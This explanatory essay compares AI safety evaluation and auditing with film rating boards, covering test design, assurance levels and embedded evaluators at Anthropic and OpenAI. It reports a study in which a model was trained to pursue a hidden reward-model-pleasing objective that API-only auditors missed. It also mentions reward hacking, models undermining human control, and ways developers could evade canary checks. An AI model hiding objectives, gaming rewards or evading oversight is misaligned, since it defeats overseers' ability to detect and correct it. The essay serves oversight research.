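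These checks take a lot of human work. Burnat and Davidson recommend at least three annotators per variant. They estimate that a class of 20 variants takes about one hour of annotators' time in total, at one judgement a minute. A safety test with 500 requests in 20 wordings each would need about 500 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements.

### *Humanity's First Exam*

A model can also fail occasionally on a question it usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 simple text and image questions. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. The exam tests ability rather than safety, but evaluators could use the same design to test refusals.

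Humanity's First Exam groups its questions into 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that change the wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, so one wrong answer out of 16 means no credit (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

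On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under the stricter rule they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. The top five could all solve every family at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores, 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the stricter rule. If its mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16). The actual 92.4% suggests that most of its mistakes were in a few families. An evaluator can't tell from the single-try average whether a model has a small chance of failing on any question or fails often on a few.

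The scores do not measure how often models fail on simple questions in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. They also wanted questions where failure would seem absurd. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' single-try scores, so the exam does not show that people would do better under the 16-answer rule. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, while most requests in existing refusal tests are text only.

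If a safety evaluator adopted the rule, a model would pass a family only by refusing all four wordings on each of four attempts. A model with a 2% chance of complying on each attempt, independent of the others, would fail about 28% of the families (1 − 0.98^16). That failure rate matters when a single harmful answer could help a criminal. But a model could also pass by refusing everything, so the test would need families of harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, which the model should answer every time.

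*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the exam also uses 432 private questions alongside 112 public ones. To keep the exam up to date, Google is offering prizes until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
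| Private items from the same pool | Tuning or filters aimed at the public items | Weaknesses that affect both sets equally | Writing extra items and replacing them as they wear out |
| Worst result among equivalent wordings | Repairs that work for only some wordings | Wordings that nobody listed | Checking that the wordings really mean the same |
| Correct answers on every repeat and variant | Occasional failures that an average hides | Failures too rare to appear in a few attempts | Many more answers to collect and score |

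Whether to use the average result over realistic wordings or the worst result depends partly on the harm. The average is a good measure for bad medical advice, but the worst result is more important for help with a biological weapon.

An evaluator could also combine these designs by dividing whole families of requests at random between a public and a private set, scoring each family by its worst result, and repeating every request several times. Software can collect the answers automatically, even as many as the 3,264 per model in *Humanity's First Exam*, which sampled each question six times. Writing new families and checking that their members are equivalent takes much more human time.

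Even this combination could miss a weakness like the one in Jiang and colleagues' altered models, which usually refused harmful requests until the researchers disturbed their internal state. An evaluator would need access to the weights to find such a weakness.

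## Who does the checking, with what access, and who pays

An AI developer decides whether an outside evaluator gets its model's weights, its test records, or only access to the finished product. The developer usually chooses the evaluator too, and may pay for the evaluation. American film distributors also pay for their ratings, but they have only one established ratings board, and it won't rate a film without seeing all of it.

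### How the American board is run

CARA is funded by fees from the companies that submit films. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, the fee depends on what the film cost to make and on the company's yearly income from distributing films. An appeal costs another 10%, which isn't refunded even if the company wins. CARA therefore earns nothing extra by giving a particular film a lenient rating. But it depends on the industry as a whole, and its chair is appointed by the head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, with the agreement of the cinema owners' association.

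CARA has eight to 13 raters at any time, three of them senior, according to Deseret News (2025). Raters aren't allowed any other connection to the entertainment industry. Ordinary raters must have a child aged between five and 15 when they start, and can serve for up to seven years. CARA keeps raters' names secret so that distributors and the public can't put pressure on them. The secrecy also means outsiders can't check whether the raters have industry ties.

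The appeals board is much closer to the industry. Each studio in the association can name three members, as can each of up to eight cinema companies. Organisations with no stake in films can have at most eight seats in total. An appeal needs nine members present, including at least three from the studios' side and three from the cinemas', but it can go ahead without any outsiders. Members can't hear an appeal about their own company's film, but they can judge a rival's, knowing that the rival may later judge theirs.

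CARA sees every version a company submits and may keep a copy, so it knew that *Scream* had taken nine attempts. It wouldn't know about a version the studio never submitted. This hardly matters for a film, because the raters watch everything in the version that reaches cinemas, but it matters more for an AI model, which nobody can test in full.

### Streaming services that rate their own films

In Britain, Netflix and Prime Video now produce BBFC ratings for their own catalogues. Netflix staff watched the films and series and tagged the sex, violence and bad language, and an algorithm used the tags to work out the ratings, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content*. The BBFC audits some of these ratings every month.

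Prime Video began rating titles in-house on 1 July 2025 after a 12-month pilot, starting with Amazon's originals and exclusives. The BBFC regularly trains Prime Video's staff and continues to audit their decisions. If the BBFC has already rated a title, Prime Video uses that rating.

These partnerships help the board cope with the size of streaming catalogues. Before HBO Max's March 2026 launch in Britain, the BBFC needed six months to rate everything on the service, even with an AI tool that flagged scenes for its officers to review. Without the tool, the job would have taken officers an estimated 1,570 working days. HBO Max is due to start rating its new releases itself.

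In a 2025 survey by the board, 77% of parents said they had more confidence in Netflix's ratings because they were based on BBFC standards. The survey measured trust, which could be high even if the ratings were poor. But the audits give the board a good way to find mistakes, because an officer can watch the same film as Netflix's staff and check whether they chose the right rating.

An AI auditor who reran a developer's safety test and got the same score would learn less than someone who rechecked a film's rating. The score could be accurate for that version of the model, but the developer might have tested ten versions and reported the one that scored highest by luck. A subscription service probably has less reason to cheat than a cinema distributor, because a 15 rating doesn't lose it ticket sales.

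### The case for an AI rating board

An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes a voluntary rating system for AI modelled on American film ratings. It argues that states are passing incompatible laws on chatbots and that small companies can't afford to build a different product for each state. Film studios had a similar problem in the 1960s, when local cinemas enforced their own vague moral codes. The industry responded with a single national system.

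Under the proposal, a developer could submit its model to an independent body, which would test it against public criteria. Labels might include "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate" and "expert-verified for legal or medical contexts". Parents could then choose a chatbot much as they choose a film, and developers would compete for their trust.

Critics might expect "certification theater", in which companies award themselves flattering labels, so the article proposes that outside researchers and consumer groups review the methods and that state attorneys general prosecute companies that falsify a rating. Texas has already reached a settlement with an AI company over claims about its product's accuracy. A few large companies might also capture the rating body and use it to keep out rivals, so its council would include small developers, regulators, academics and consumer groups, all serving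 short, staggered terms. The model is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its votes equally among business, environmental and social interests.

The film system the article recommends lacks most of these protections. CARA keeps its raters' ballots secret, and studios and cinemas dominate its appeals. Its reputation has survived anyway, perhaps because parents can watch a film and judge whether the rating was fair. They have no comparable way to check a "child-safe" label on a chatbot.

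The proposal also doesn't address surface changes, which public criteria make easier. Voluntary labels would do nothing about people who want a dangerous product. A parent may look for the safest chatbot, but someone planning a biological attack won't mind using an unrated one. The proposal suits companion apps for teenagers much better than it suits tests for dangerous capabilities.

In late 2025 Meta described what teenagers see on Instagram as "guided by PG-13 ratings". *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the Motion Picture Association told the company to disassociate its teen accounts and AI tools from the film rating system. Meta agreed to limits the following March, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be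 Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) now states that the association doesn't rate or endorse anything on Instagram. The association was protecting a trademark, but its objection was also reasonable, because parents who trusted the PG-13 label might have assumed that somebody outside Meta was applying it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in place of ratings. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much an auditor has seen and how much readers can rely on the result. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

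| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could stay hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Several versions through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence of this ability" | Anything the company conceals on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the models' internals, samples of training and test logs, and staff interviews | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
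| 3, high | Years. All weights, training data and detailed logs, with continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it wants to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

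In January 2026 the best existing assessments were at level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, with enough investment. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out these assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But Brundage and colleagues openly acknowledge that the cheaper audits prove little.

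At level 1, the auditor can test several versions of a model but has to trust the company that there were no others. Level 2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to catch a company that reports only its favourable results. The auditor's chance of doing so still depends on the sample of logs. Suppose a developer tests ten variants, keeps a log of each test and releases the best variant. An auditor who sees a random 20% of the company's test logs has about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the nine discarded variants (1 − 0.8^9). If the developer instead failed a test once, changed the model and then passed, only one log records the failure, and the auditor has a 20% chance of seeing it. A company that picks the sample itself can reduce both chances to zero.

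The auditor's test questions also need protection. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on them without permission. They also suggest adding marked items, called canary data, to the test. For example, an auditor might insert a long random string that appears nowhere else. If a later model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on the test. Failure to complete it is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't, because a developer can delete the string from the training data or write close imitations of the questions without it.

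Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to choose their own methods and to set their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. A company that defines the scope narrowly enough can get a clean report on its safest product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.

### What access did for four teams of auditors

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that an audit's success can depend on what the auditors have access to. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. The teams didn't know the objective or how the model had acquired it.

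The objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that score another model's answers during tuning. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws. It also exploited others it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of giving answers that reward models score highly, not just a list of habits.

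Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an API and did not find the objective.

The experiment doesn't establish whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. One team's failure is also weak evidence that the task is impossible through an API, since a better team or more time might have been enough. And the training data contained documents that practically explained the objective, whereas a flaw that emerged by accident might leave no such evidence in the data. Still, the fourth team's access resembled what AI companies have often given outside evaluators, and an auditor with only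 that access could easily miss a model's real objective.

None of the teams had to find out which versions the developer had discarded. An auditor needs the company's test records to do that, and even a complete set of weights doesn't contain them.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

A company that doesn't like its auditor's conclusions can hire a more agreeable one next time. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contracts so companies can't shop for easy terms, and for public disclosure of who paid whom. They also want a waiting period before people move between an auditing firm and a company it audits.

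Auditors should get the same fee whatever they find, but they may still be lenient with a developer to win its next contract. In other professions, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because there are few leading developers.

Insurers could pay instead, and they would have a strong reason to want an accurate risk estimate. A regulator could collect money from every developer and distribute it, or the industry could fund audits through a levy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these options work and didn't choose between them, although their description of level 3 rules out payment by the audited company.

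CARA's system is a partial precedent for a levy. Studios pay fees set by a fixed schedule, and they can't take a film to a cheaper or more lenient American board with the same standing. AI companies could copy this arrangement without adopting age ratings.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may hesitate to criticise it, because the developer can refuse access to the next model. Film critics can buy a ticket, but evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

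### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, now has six researchers working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement in October. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can require them to remove material in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

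The arrangement soon led to a public disagreement. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but only someone with the private document could see how close the estimate was to two.

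METR published its own assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Closer access seems to have given METR better evidence, but the public can't read it.

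Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, and it acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to its examiners. CARA's rule against industry ties is stricter, but it is also easier to follow, because a film board can recruit almost any parent, while few people outside the AI industry know how to investigate an advanced model.

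METR's researchers could probably learn about discarded variants and changes made after a failed test, because they can use internal tools and question the staff who ran the tests. A count of variants doesn't obviously fall into any category of information that Anthropic can remove, although the details of a training change might. But the November assessment was about the speed of progress, and so far METR has not published how many versions Anthropic tried before passing a safety test. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

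### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's evaluators used to work mostly from outside. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final version, a "railfree" version apparently without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results. An evaluator with this access cannot independently find out what the company tried first.

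Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need to see more than a model's final version. Tests of that version, it says, could not have caught the causes of recent incidents, including a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Risks may also come from a company's internal use of a model before release, or from gaps in its monitoring.

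In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo's agreement covers more stages of development than any other whose details are public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use. That is a big commitment for Apollo, which Brundage and colleagues estimated had only 15 to 20 staff in January. The team may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

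Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it will assess how well these tests capture the behaviour they are meant to measure. Transluce is well placed to notice a test that a model could pass by changing only superficially.

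Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot program as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

Apollo's researchers may well see several stages of the same model and what changed between them. Transluce's may find out how OpenAI responded to a bad result. Each group can learn this only if the relevant records fall within its scope, and records of a discarded variant from another project or a failed biology test might not. An employee could learn of either by chance while talking to a colleague, which is one practical reason employee-level access would be more useful.

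### Promised and compulsory audits

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). The promise is part of a voluntary September accord, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent "auditors or evaluators". That wording is loose enough to include existing arrangements, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way of keeping the pledge.

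Companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what good internal controls look like, because the accord's minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing auditors. An auditor hired to check a company's written policies could do so without reading any test logs. To find discarded variants, the auditor would need a contract that grants access to the logs of every version the company tested, which the public pledge does not guarantee.

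Illinois is the first American state to require large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The reporting laws in California and New York rely much more on what companies say about themselves. A legal duty to be audited removes one of the worst pressures on an auditor, because the company can no longer respond to a critical report by giving up audits, though it could still look for a different auditor.

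A yearly audit may take place months after a model's release, when the staff who ran the tests have moved on to the next model. The auditor would then depend on the developer's records. If the developer saved only the final result, even an honest, expert auditor would find one good score and no record of any earlier attempts.
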